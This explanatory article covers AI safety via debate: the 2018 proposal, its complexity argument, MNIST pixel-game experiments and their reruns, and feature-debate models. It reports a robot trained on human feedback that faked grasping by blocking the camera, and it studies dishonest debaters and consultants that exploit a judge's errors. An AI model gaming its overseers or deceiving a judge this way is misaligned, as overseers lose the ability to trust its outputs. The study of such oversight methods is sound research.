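# AI safety via debate, from image-classification experiments to debates between language models

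## What the 2018 proposal claimed

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may know far less about the subject than they do, and the judge's verdict decides which system earns a reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, proposed the method in May 2018. They reported one small experiment, but spent most of their paper discussing why debate should favour the truth and how it might fail to.

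*AI safety via debate* was meant to fix a weakness in training on human feedback. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray described a system that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, each picking the better of two short video clips. But such training rewards whatever looks right to the viewer. One robot trained to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth.

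Drawing white lines solved the problem because people could see what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the proposal, gives harder cases, such as a system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. A person watching that system may have no idea whether its behaviour is good or where to draw the lines. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested rewarding a second, equally able AI system for exposing the first system's tricks.

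### The rules

A debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question, or a proposed action to assess.
2. Each debater names an answer. They may name the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements to the judge, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

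The developer trains the debaters by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. The precedent was the board game Go. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that no human player could have told AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which move to make next. The program still reached superhuman strength by playing itself, because it is easy to check who has won a finished game. Debate aims to make it similarly easy to judge answers to hard questions.

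A training process cannot reward both debaters for being honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty that it could apply. Two debaters with a shared reward could settle on lies that agree with each other, whereas a debater that gains by exposing its opponent's lie will report it.

The announcement illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska. The other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds better because it is warm. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them makes a claim that the judge can assess and the other sees no way to rebut. By then the judge has learned of a passport problem they had not considered, without having to research every possible destination. If the honest answer is that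 Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, a debater can argue for that too, and the judge should reward that answer if it withstands the other debater's objections.

Debaters in this game choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving the honest debater the correct one and the dishonest debater a wrong one. This matters most with human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. The reasoning is that if the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so a system trained to play well and free to choose its side would choose the truth.

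### Five claims

The case for the game comes down to five claims, and they are the yardstick for every experiment since.

The central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving, Christiano and Amodei treated this claim as an empirical matter in any given setting, not as something they could prove. Whether it holds depends on the debaters, the subject and above all the judge.

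If the central claim is right, lying is a losing strategy, so both debaters tell the truth when they play as well as possible. This is a claim about equilibrium, a state of play in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. Real systems never play perfectly, so in practice their behaviour near the equilibrium matters. The authors hoped that debaters there might sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead anyone, though they conceded that this hope was far from a solid argument.

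*AI safety via debate* claimed that self-play could train debaters to play honestly and keep them close to honest play. Self-play had worked very well for Go and chess, but no theory guaranteed that it would work for debate, and the paper described one way it could fail. Both debaters could learn to be honest and, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while.

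The strength claim is that systems trained by debate can be about as capable as systems trained without it. The proposal needs this to be true because developers will hesitate to use debate if it produces weaker systems than ordinary training. One reason to doubt the claim is that arguing a case well may take more capacity than knowing the answer. *AI safety via debate* mainly responds that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, and that strong systems might come to do it anyway.

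The last claim, about short debates, is that one short line of argument can stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments. "Alaska is the best place to go" implicitly compares Alaska with every other destination. If there were a thousand places, a judge would need 999 comparisons to check it. The opposing debater needs to name only one better place, and if he picks his strongest candidate and still loses, the judge can reasonably ignore the rest. For this to work, one exposed flaw has to be enough to lose the debate. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered, and the authors worried that human judges would find the one-flaw rule unnatural.

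### The argument from complexity theory

The theorem in the 2018 paper states the equilibrium claim and the short-debate claim precisely enough to prove them. It does not support the training claim or the strength claim.

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A "reasonable" amount, in the technical sense used here, grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. An amount that doubles with every added item is not reasonable. For 50 items, squaring gives 2,500 steps, while doubling with each item gives about a quadrillion.

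Irving, Christiano and Amodei modelled the judge as a computer with a reasonable amount of time. The problems that such a judge can solve alone make up the class called P.

Now suppose the judge has one brilliant adviser, who supplies an answer and the evidence for it, so the judge only has to check the answer instead of finding it. Problems whose answers can be checked quickly in this way make up the class NP. An example from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if the adviser supplies 300 names, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs.

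The adviser is much less useful when the answer is no. If he reports that Facebook contains no such group, nobody knows of a short proof that he could always give. Adding an opponent helps, because the opponent will name a group if one exists. If the opponent can't name one, the judge can believe the adviser.

Each further turn adds another layer of this kind. In symbols, let q be the question and H the judge's final check, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

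- judge alone: H(q)
- one adviser: ∃x H(q, x)
- debate: ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …)

The third line has the form of a question about a board game. White can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end. Questions of this form, with a reasonable number of turns and a quick check at the end, make up the class PSPACE, named for computer memory, which computer scientists also call space. A debate with ten turns and ten possible statements at each turn can go ten billion ways, though the judge hears only ten statements. A computer can work out who wins under best play by going through the possible debates one at a time, storing little more than the current one and overwriting it with the next. This takes a very long time but very little memory. As the computer scientist Ryan Williams puts it in Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms,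 a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time."

The theorem is that, with optimal play on both sides, debate before a judge with reasonable time can answer any question in PSPACE. The size of this gain is unknown, because complexity theorists suspect that PSPACE is much larger than P but nobody has proved it. Even whether P and NP differ was still an open question in December 2026. If P and PSPACE are equal, then in this theory debate would give the judge no answers that the judge could not have worked out alone.

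The 2018 paper's example of counting prime numbers shows how a short exchange can settle a long calculation. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob objects, so Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the step.

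| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to 15 being prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the error somewhere else but not avoided it, because a false total must have at least one false part. If she had said six, she could have answered truthfully at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing something true. The judge checks four small additions and tests one number, without ever counting the primes. This work grows very slowly with the size of the range, since a million numbers take 20 halvings and a trillion take 40.

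The same method settles disputes about any long deterministic calculation. Alice states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. The method fails if every step involves some randomness, because Alice can choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together produce an extremely improbable result, leaving Bob no single step to identify as wrong. "AI safety via debate" acknowledges this and leaves it as an open problem.

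The theorem rests on three assumptions, which the prime example illustrates. First, the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob must know the true count for each half to attack the right one, and if he knows only that seven is wrong, he has to guess. Later theoretical work has tried to relax this assumption. Second, both debaters play optimally. If Bob disputes the count for 1–8 in the first round, where Alice told the truth, her lie survives. Third, the judge is limited but makes no mistakes within those limits. A judge who believes that 15 is prime will give Alice the win however well Bob plays. This third assumption is harmless for arithmetic, but much less so for choosing a holiday or for anything people have strong feelings about. "AI safety via debate" holds that there must be some level of judge competence above which only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but leaves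 it to experiments to find out whether people are above that level.

Complexity theorists had known for decades before the proposal that a single all-powerful adviser can convince a limited checker of any true answer in PSPACE, as long as the checker can ask random questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why the judge still needs a second debater. The single-adviser proofs require a task with an exact mathematical definition. When the check depends on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a formula, the single-adviser theorem fails, but competition between advisers can still lead the judge to the right answer.

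### Testing debate without language

The natural next step, a debate in English between two AI systems, was not feasible in 2018 for two reasons. Language models were too weak; according to the announcement, "today's natural language modeling is insufficient for this task". The proposal also concerned systems more capable than their judges, and no such debater was available to test because the systems of the time were worse than people at most tasks.

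"AI safety via debate" used images for its experiment, and gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, and they could reveal only a limited number of single pixels. This raised the accuracy of a simple judge program from 59.4% to 88.9%. Most of the later experiments with stories also rely on an information gap between debaters and judge.

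An information gap is convenient for experiments because the experimenter knows the right answer, the debaters have a real advantage, and ordinary people or modest models can play every part. The experiment has to limit what the debaters reveal, or they could show the judge everything and close the gap. But a judge can also be weaker in skill. A judge who lacks a fact can use it once a debater supplies it, while one who lacks the skill to follow a proof may not benefit from seeing every line. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, make this criticism of the early language experiments and argue that the gap should ideally come from several kinds of ability. A good result with hidden text is therefore some evidence for the central claim, but it doesn't show that debate works when the judge is less skilled than the debaters, which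 is the case the proposal was written for.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer after a debate. An accuracy of 80% means little unless compared with the same judge's accuracy without a debate.

The simplest comparison is direct judging, in which the judge answers with no help from any AI system. It helps researchers avoid crediting the debate with what the judge already knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes this condition because human judges may already know the answer, and the question may have been in a model's training data. When the experiment hides a text from the judge, a second version lets the judge read the text and then answer alone, which shows roughly how well the judge could do with no information gap.

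The other comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one of two answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced the term in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The experimenters choose the adviser's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback. If the people giving the feedback cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

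Comparing debate with consultancy isolates the opponent's contribution, since everything else about the session can stay much the same, but consultancy is also easy to beat. A judge who always trusts the consultant will be right 50% of the time, whereas a real assistant trained on human feedback may be right far more often, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Kenton and colleagues set a higher standard for strong evidence in favour of debate. It should clearly beat a judge who answers directly without the hidden text, and ideally do as well as a judge who has read it.

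## The pixel game on MNIST and its reruns

Researchers often first test image-recognition programs on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Even a simple program can name almost every digit from the whole image, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei let their judge see only four or six pixels.

### The judge and the debaters

The researchers trained the judge, a small neural network, before any debate took place. For each training image, it received the correct digit and a few pixels chosen at random from those that contained ink. They trained one judge on six pixels per image and another on four. Given random pixels from new images, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

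The researchers then froze the judge, meaning that it learned nothing more. OpenAI's paper explains that training the judge during the debates would require someone to tell it the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody can do that.

The honest and the dishonest debater took turns revealing single ink pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

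The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, not with trained models. Game-playing programs use this method when a game has too many possible continuations to check. An image with 100 ink pixels, for example, allows about 860 billion six-move games. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations, called rollouts, and used the judge to determine who would win each one. It kept a tally for every move so that later rollouts could focus on the moves that had done well.

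The search also gave a bonus to moves it had rarely tried, so that an unlucky start did not rule out a good move. A move tried n times, out of N tries from the same position, got a bonus proportional to √N / (1 + n). After 10,000 rollouts, the debater played the move that the search had tried most often.

The debaters' search ran the judge on the test image itself, so they could find out exactly how the judge would react to any set of pixels. The researchers wanted to model ideal debaters, whose skill does not drop on unfamiliar images. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but none for the training claim, because nobody trained a debater.

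### What precommitment changed

The researchers played the game with and without precommitment. With precommitment, each debater named its digit before the first pixel was revealed and couldn't change it. The judge then compared its scores for those two digits and ignored the other eight. To give the dishonest debater its best chance, the researchers played nine games for each image, one for each false digit. If the dishonest debater won any of the nine, they counted the image as a win for it.

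Without precommitment, the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit. It won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong digits.

| Pixels shown | Who moved first | Judge with random pixels | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest debater | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
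| 6 | Honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The precommitment figures include a correction for luck. Tree search is partly random, so a debater with nine attempts will sometimes win one by chance. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without the correction, the honest debater's win rate falls from 88.9% to 87.7% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 83.8% with four.

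Precommitment raised the honest debater's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and by 25.5 with four. In a six-pixel game, the honest debater reveals only three pixels. If the image shows a 5 and the opponent has committed to 6, all three can be used to rule out a 6, whereas if the opponent is free to switch, they have to rule out every other digit at once.

The researchers connected this result to their claim about short debates. When a debater declares its argument in advance, the debate has to cover fewer possible arguments, so a short exchange can settle more.

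Moving second was an advantage in every version of the game. The second player can use any winning strategy available to the first by ignoring the opponent's previous move, and it also reveals the last pixel. Without precommitment, the honest debater's win rate was 14 to 17 percentage points higher when it moved second. With precommitment, the difference was only about three points. The honest debater did worst when it moved first in a four-pixel game without precommitment, winning 51.0% of the time, barely above the judge's 48.2% accuracy on random pixels.

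### How a lie fails, and which lies succeed

In one game from OpenAI's announcement, the image shows a 5 and Alice argues that it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, where the two digits look much the same. Bob, the honest debater, reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes in MNIST have no ink. After six pixels, the judge decides that the digit is a 5.

Alice has to argue for a 6 using evidence from a real 5. She can show the parts that the two digits share, but Bob can show the parts that only the 5 has. OpenAI's researchers thought this would hold more generally, since an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. That would explain why six pixels, half of them chosen by a liar, helped the judge more than six random ones.

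This advantage disappears when the false digit has ink almost everywhere the true one does. An 8 covers most of the strokes of a 5, so hardly any ink in a 5 is evidence against an 8. A 9 covers most of a 4 in the same way. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

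The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The rules allowed the debaters to reveal only ink, so the honest debater could not show that spot. The researchers suspected that this rule was why falsely claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9 worked so well.

### What the headline result measures

In the experiment's best-known result, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. In a debate, players who have seen the whole image choose the pixels, and they also oppose each other. The 2018 experiment could not separate these two effects, because it had no condition in which a single adviser chose all the pixels.

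The two percentages also come from different tasks. The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between only two in the debates with precommitment, which is easier. But the honest debater had to win a separate game against each of the nine wrong digits. If the judge had tossed a coin each time, the honest debater would have won all nine games for about one in 500 images.

The win rate without precommitment is a closer match for the random-pixel score, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. By this comparison, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. These gains are still substantial, given that one player was trying to mislead the judge.

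*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI systems on human feedback, called the results promising but left open whether truth has the same advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The pixel game could not be used to settle either question, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and no person acted as judge.

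### A replication, and a classifier trained on verdicts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits Vojta Kovařík with showing how to train an image classifier through debate. Kovařík and four colleagues first rebuilt the 2018 game with a more standard form of tree search and got results close to the original ones. But they tested their strongest debaters on only 100 images, compared with 10,000 in the 2018 experiment. With 100 images, a win rate of 85% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

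The team also varied the length of the debates and the strength of the debaters, from random moves up to 100,000 rollouts per move. The honest debater won more often when the debaters revealed more pixels. Moving second was a large advantage for weak debaters, but it mostly disappeared for strong ones. The team concluded that being able to react to the opponent was not decisive. They thought the second player did better mainly because tree search works better with fewer moves left to plan. If so, part of the second-mover advantage in the 2018 table came from imperfect play.

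The game also worked on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, though the honest debater won somewhat less often. The team thought this was because the images have more non-black pixels. They estimated that this gave the debaters roughly ten times as many moves to consider at each turn, which made a search of the same size less thorough.

Kovařík's team pointed out that the equilibrium claim concerns how often debaters who choose their own answers would choose the true one under optimal play, which the honest debater's win rate does not quite measure. Suppose that, for a particular image of a 5, the answer "5" beats "3", "3" beats "8" and "8" beats "5", and that all three beat every other digit. As in rock, paper, scissors, each debater should then pick the true answer a third of the time. The 2018 scoring would count this image as a loss for honesty, because one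 lie beats the truth. Conversely, a true answer that beats 99.9% of randomly chosen lies could still lose to one particular lie, which a strong debater would find. The team did not measure how often debaters would choose the truth because they lacked the computing power.

They did, however, use debates to train a neural network to recognise digits from whole images without showing it the correct labels. For each image, the network proposed a digit. One tree-search debater defended that digit, while the other tried to make the judge prefer a different one. If the network's digit won, training pushed the network towards that answer. If it lost, training left the network unchanged.

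Training was stable, and the network's final accuracy was significantly higher than the honest debater's win rate in the same debates. The team thought some of the wrong verdicts had cancelled out during training. This experiment was closer to the original proposal than the 2018 one, because it used the verdicts to train a system that could then answer without a debate.

Two details weaken the result. The judge had learned from correctly labelled images, so the network was learning from those labels indirectly. The debaters were also weak, with only 100 rollouts per move, and the team acknowledged that random moves would have trained the network about as well. So the experiment shows that a network can learn from debate verdicts, but not that skilled debating makes those verdicts more useful.

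### Adding a single adviser

*my personal research agenda version 1* includes the comparison with consultancy that the 2018 experiment lacked. It also changes the rules of the debate to match the theory more closely. As in the prime-counting example, only the first debater proposes an answer, here a digit, and the second tries to lower the judge's confidence in it. The image is a grid of 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them. The first debater named the correct digit about 95% of the time, compared with about 90% for the consultant.

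This consultant chooses its own answer by looking for the digit and four cells that together make the judge most confident. It therefore names the true digit only when that is the easiest one to convince the judge of.

A larger rerun used the same grid to investigate why debate had done better. It covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The experimenters also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which every category had the same average image and the same simple correlations between pixels, so the classifiers had to rely on subtler patterns.

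As in 2018, the experimenters trained a judge on random evidence and then froze it. The 2018 debaters used tree search, but here there were only 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so a computer could work out perfect play.

The experimenters could also weaken the players. A full-strength player always made its best move, while a weaker one ranked its possible moves and picked at random from a set number of the best ones, such as 10 or 100. The weakest player revealed random cells, but it still named the category that the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 sets of cells.

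The main measure was how often the consultant or the first debater named the right category, because that is the answer a user would receive. The table shows this and the judge's accuracy when it saw four random cells. The debate figures are for games in which the players took turns revealing one cell at a time.

| Images | Classifier that sees the whole image | Judge alone, four random cells | Weakest player | Consultant at full strength | Debate at full strength |
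|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

At full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six collections, by 5 to 23 points. But the consultant's answers had become less accurate as it grew stronger. On whitened MNIST, its accuracy fell from 94.7% at its weakest to 72.0% at its strongest. Debate's accuracy stayed close to that of the weakest player throughout.

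The consultant got worse because the judge had learned only from random cells. For some images, a few unusual sets of cells made the judge confident in the wrong category. A weak consultant rarely found those sets, and it chose a category based on the judge's average reaction, which was usually right. A strong consultant could search every combination of category and cells and chose the one that convinced the judge most, even when the category was wrong.

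In a debate, the opponent controls two of the four cells, so the first debater cannot assemble one of these misleading sets alone. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mainly stopped the first debater from exploiting the judge's mistakes. They found little sign that exchanging evidence helped the judge reach answers it could not have reached otherwise. With each method at its best strength, debate's answers were at most 2.9 points more accurate than the consultant's, and the lead was under one point on four of the six collections.

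On ordinary MNIST, the full-strength consultant raised the frozen judge's accuracy from 60.6% to 90.4%, while debate raised it to 89.9%. A large improvement over random evidence therefore did not require an opponent, which is relevant to interpreting the 2018 headline figure even though the two games were not identical. On the other five collections, the judge was 2 to 14 points more accurate with debate than with the full-strength consultant.

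Weakening the consultant worked well here because random parts of an image usually contain some useful evidence. The experimenters noted that this would not be true of many other tasks. Random lines from a book, for example, are unlikely to help answer a specific question about it. On such tasks a developer might need a strong consultant to find the evidence, and an opponent would then be more useful for stopping the consultant from misleading the judge.

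### Training the judge as well

A frozen judge is a poor match for the error-free judge of the complexity theorem, because the players can find evidence that fools it. The experimenters ran the game again with judges that kept learning. After each game, they updated the judge using the correct category, and the players then adapted to the new judge. Over time, the judge learned to interpret evidence that the players had chosen strategically.

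In theory, an opponent lets the judge apply a stricter test. A consultant only has to find four cells that support its answer, while a debater has to find two that still support its answer whatever two cells the opponent adds. If this stricter test helped with recognising images, a well-trained judge should have done better with debate than with consultancy.

Debate did not clearly outperform consultancy. When the judge could see which category the first player had named, the consultant was right on 94.4% of MNIST images. In debates where each side revealed two cells at once, the first debater was right on 93.4% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rules. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 75.5% for consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% for debate. Debates in which the players alternated single cells did clearly worse, at about 88% to 89% on MNIST, and the experimenters had no clear explanation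 for this.

The experimenters also tested whether the judge was using the adversarial structure of the debate, by training other judges on games that hid who had revealed each cell. Hiding this made little difference when the judge could see the category that the first debater had named. The judge had mostly learned to believe the first debater, while remaining sceptical enough that debaters usually gained nothing by lying. When the judge could not see the named category, knowing who had revealed each cell did help. In the two-turn version on MNIST, for example, accuracy was 92.3% with that information and 87.0% without it. The judge trained with a consultant did better than both, at 95.8%.

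The comparison may have favoured consultancy, because the consultant had a wider choice of evidence than either debater. To save computing time, the experimenters let the players consider only a sample of the possible moves, and they gave each method the same budget of 1,296 checks with the judge per image. The consultant could use all of them to compare complete sets of four cells. In the two-turn debate, the first debater considered 36 pairs of cells and the opponent considered 36 replies to each.

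It is unclear whether the trained or the frozen judge is the better guide to how debate would work in practice. The trained judge fits the theorem's assumptions more closely, so it better tests whether debate works for the reason the theorem gives. But training it required the right answer to every question, which is why the 2018 researchers had ruled it out. A person judging questions that nobody can answer is more like the frozen judge, with habits and weaknesses that a capable adviser could learn to exploit. An opponent that reduces the harm from this exploitation could still be useful, even if the complexity theory does little to explain why.

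The rerun also showed a problem with letting both debaters name the same answer, as the original proposal does. In one version, the second debater named its own category and was scored on how much more strongly the judge favoured that category than the first debater's. When the first debater had named a category that no rival could beat, the second did best by naming the same one. The scores then cancelled out, and neither debater had a reason to reveal useful evidence. If the judge could not see the named categories, its accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, roughly the same as when it saw random cells, even though the first debater's answer was right 94% of the time in the two-turn version. Making the second debater wait until all the cells were visible before naming its category raised the judge's accuracy to 88%.

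The experimenters did not rule out that debate would help more with more capable judges or on other tasks. In the complexity argument, debaters help by doing calculations that the judge has no time to do, whereas in the pixel game the judge mainly lacks evidence and the debaters cannot explain what they reveal. To test a very simple form of explanation, the experimenters let the debaters attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell they revealed. These signals had no preset meaning, so the debaters and the judge had to develop one during training. The debaters mostly used them to repeat the category that the first debater had already named, and accuracy hardly changed.

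## Why debate needed words

In the pixel game, a debater could lie only when it named a digit at the start. Every later move revealed a real pixel, so the honest debater had no further lies to refute.

A 2019 mathematical model helps explain how much this rule limits a debate. A game in which people argue about photographs of cats and dogs gives some idea of what changes when the debaters can talk.

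### Debates that only reveal facts

Vojta Kovařík and Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the model, called feature debate, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* It represents the world as a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The answer to a question is a number that depends on those features and also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and anything in between is a probability.

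Both debaters see every feature. Each names an answer, and they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate odds for every possible world and updates them correctly as features are revealed, except that it treats each feature as if it had come up by chance, ignoring that a debater picked it for a reason.

The scoring rewards a debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate. If f̂ is that estimate and a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, then:

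first debater's score = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

Suppose the first debater answered 1, the second answered 0, and the judge's final estimate is 0.8. The first debater scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the second scores −0.6.

Debaters in this model cannot misstate a feature. Kovařík and Carey left out such lies because the opponent could point to the false value and the judge could check it, so no good debater would tell one.

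The outcome depends heavily on the length of the debate. An honest debater who can reveal N features can show the judge everything the answer depends on without the opponent's cooperation, but if the answer depends on even one more feature than that, the judge can end up certain of the wrong answer.

Suppose two debaters argue over whether a bridge is safe, which requires all 20 of its bolts to be sound. As far as the judge knows, each bolt is equally likely to be sound or cracked, but in fact all 20 are sound. Each debater has ten turns. The honest debater reveals ten sound bolts. The opponent opens with the false answer that the bridge is unsafe, then spends its turns making true statements about the colour of the paint. The judge now puts the chance that the other ten bolts are all sound at 1 in 1,024, and concludes that the bridge is almost certainly unsafe.

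On other questions, the judge can only guess until all the information is revealed. One example is parity, which is whether a list of hidden bits, each 0 or 1, contains an odd or even number of 1s. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a judge who has seen every bit but one still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly.

If 1s are rare, the judge can be confident at each step and still keep changing its answer. Suppose there are 11 bits, each with a 1% chance of being 1, and all of them happen to be 1. After seeing the first bit, the judge is 91% sure that the number of 1s is odd. After the second, the judge is 92% sure that it is even, and each further bit reverses the answer.

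OpenAI's 2018 paper suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements in a debate. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate is not working.

Kovařík and Carey suggested swapping the speaking order as well. Suppose that if both debaters play their best, the judge ends at 0.3 in one order and at 0.7 in the other. If the order is random, every answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally good for a debater. Whatever the true answer is, at least one of these is off by 0.2 or more, and the debate may produce it.

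In the model, a dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that a second, equally unlikely fact would cancel out. The judge's estimate drops to zero and stays there until the honest debater spends a turn revealing the second fact. Some problems take one turn to raise and several to answer, so the honest debater runs out of time. For example, a debater can accuse a drug trial of fraud in one sentence, but refuting the accusation may take many.

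### When revealing facts is enough

Feature debate works better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently, like survey replies from different people. The judge can then multiply the odds by a fixed factor for each piece, regardless of what else the debaters have shown. Each debater shows its strongest evidence, and it no longer matters who speaks first.

Suppose the odds start even and each debater shows two pieces of evidence. One debater's evidence multiplies the odds by 8 and by 4, and the other's divides them by 4 and by 2. The judge ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the only remaining piece would have doubled the odds, the full evidence supports 8 to 1, or 89%. Stopping early left the judge's probability nine percentage points too low, whereas in the bridge debate it reversed the verdict.

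If the debaters show their best evidence first, the judge also knows that a debater's remaining evidence is no stronger than the last piece it showed. This limits how wrong the estimate can be, provided the judge knows roughly how much evidence remains, because a side with very many weak arguments left could still deserve to win.

The model also gives good results when some features matter much less than others and the pattern is known in advance. In this version, each turn reveals one more binary digit of a feature, much as someone might learn a person's city before their street. If each feature can affect the answer half as much as the one before it, the error after N rounds is at most L / 2^⌊√N⌋, where L measures how sharply the answer can change with the features and the brackets mean rounding down. With L equal to 1, the error is at most 1/32 after 25 rounds and 1/1,024 after 100.

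Kovařík and Carey thought these favourable conditions were fairly restrictive, but they expected most real debates to be less erratic than one about parity. They gave the example of buying a car, where weighing independent pros and cons is a reasonable approximation.

### Claims about more than the judge can see

Rohin Shah, who later worked on Kenton and colleagues' experiments, argued that the failures came from the rules of feature debate and not from debate itself. In feature debate, the judge learns only the facts that the debaters reveal, so the verdict can reflect only the calculations the judge has time to do with those facts. Shah argued informally that this reduced the class of problems debate could solve from PSPACE to P, the class the judge could solve alone.

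Shah thinks feature debate lacks a way to make a claim about a large part of the question and have the opponent challenge it. Adding one makes the bridge debate easy, because the honest debater can say that every bolt is sound and ask the opponent to name a cracked one. The judge then inspects the bolt the opponent names and finds it sound.

Parity becomes manageable too. If a list has 1,024 hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, revealing ten of them still leaves the judge with exactly a 50% chance of guessing whether the number of 1s is odd or even. But suppose Alice can make claims, and she says the number is odd when it is even. Bob challenges her, so she has to say whether each half of the list contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Her two claims must add up to an odd total, so at least one of them is false. Bob disputes the half with the false claim, and Alice has to split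 it again.

The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,024 bits to 512, then 256, and after ten steps only one bit is left. The judge looks at that bit and sees that Alice was wrong. This is the halving method from the prime-counting example, applied to a question where revealed facts alone don't help the judge until the last one is revealed.

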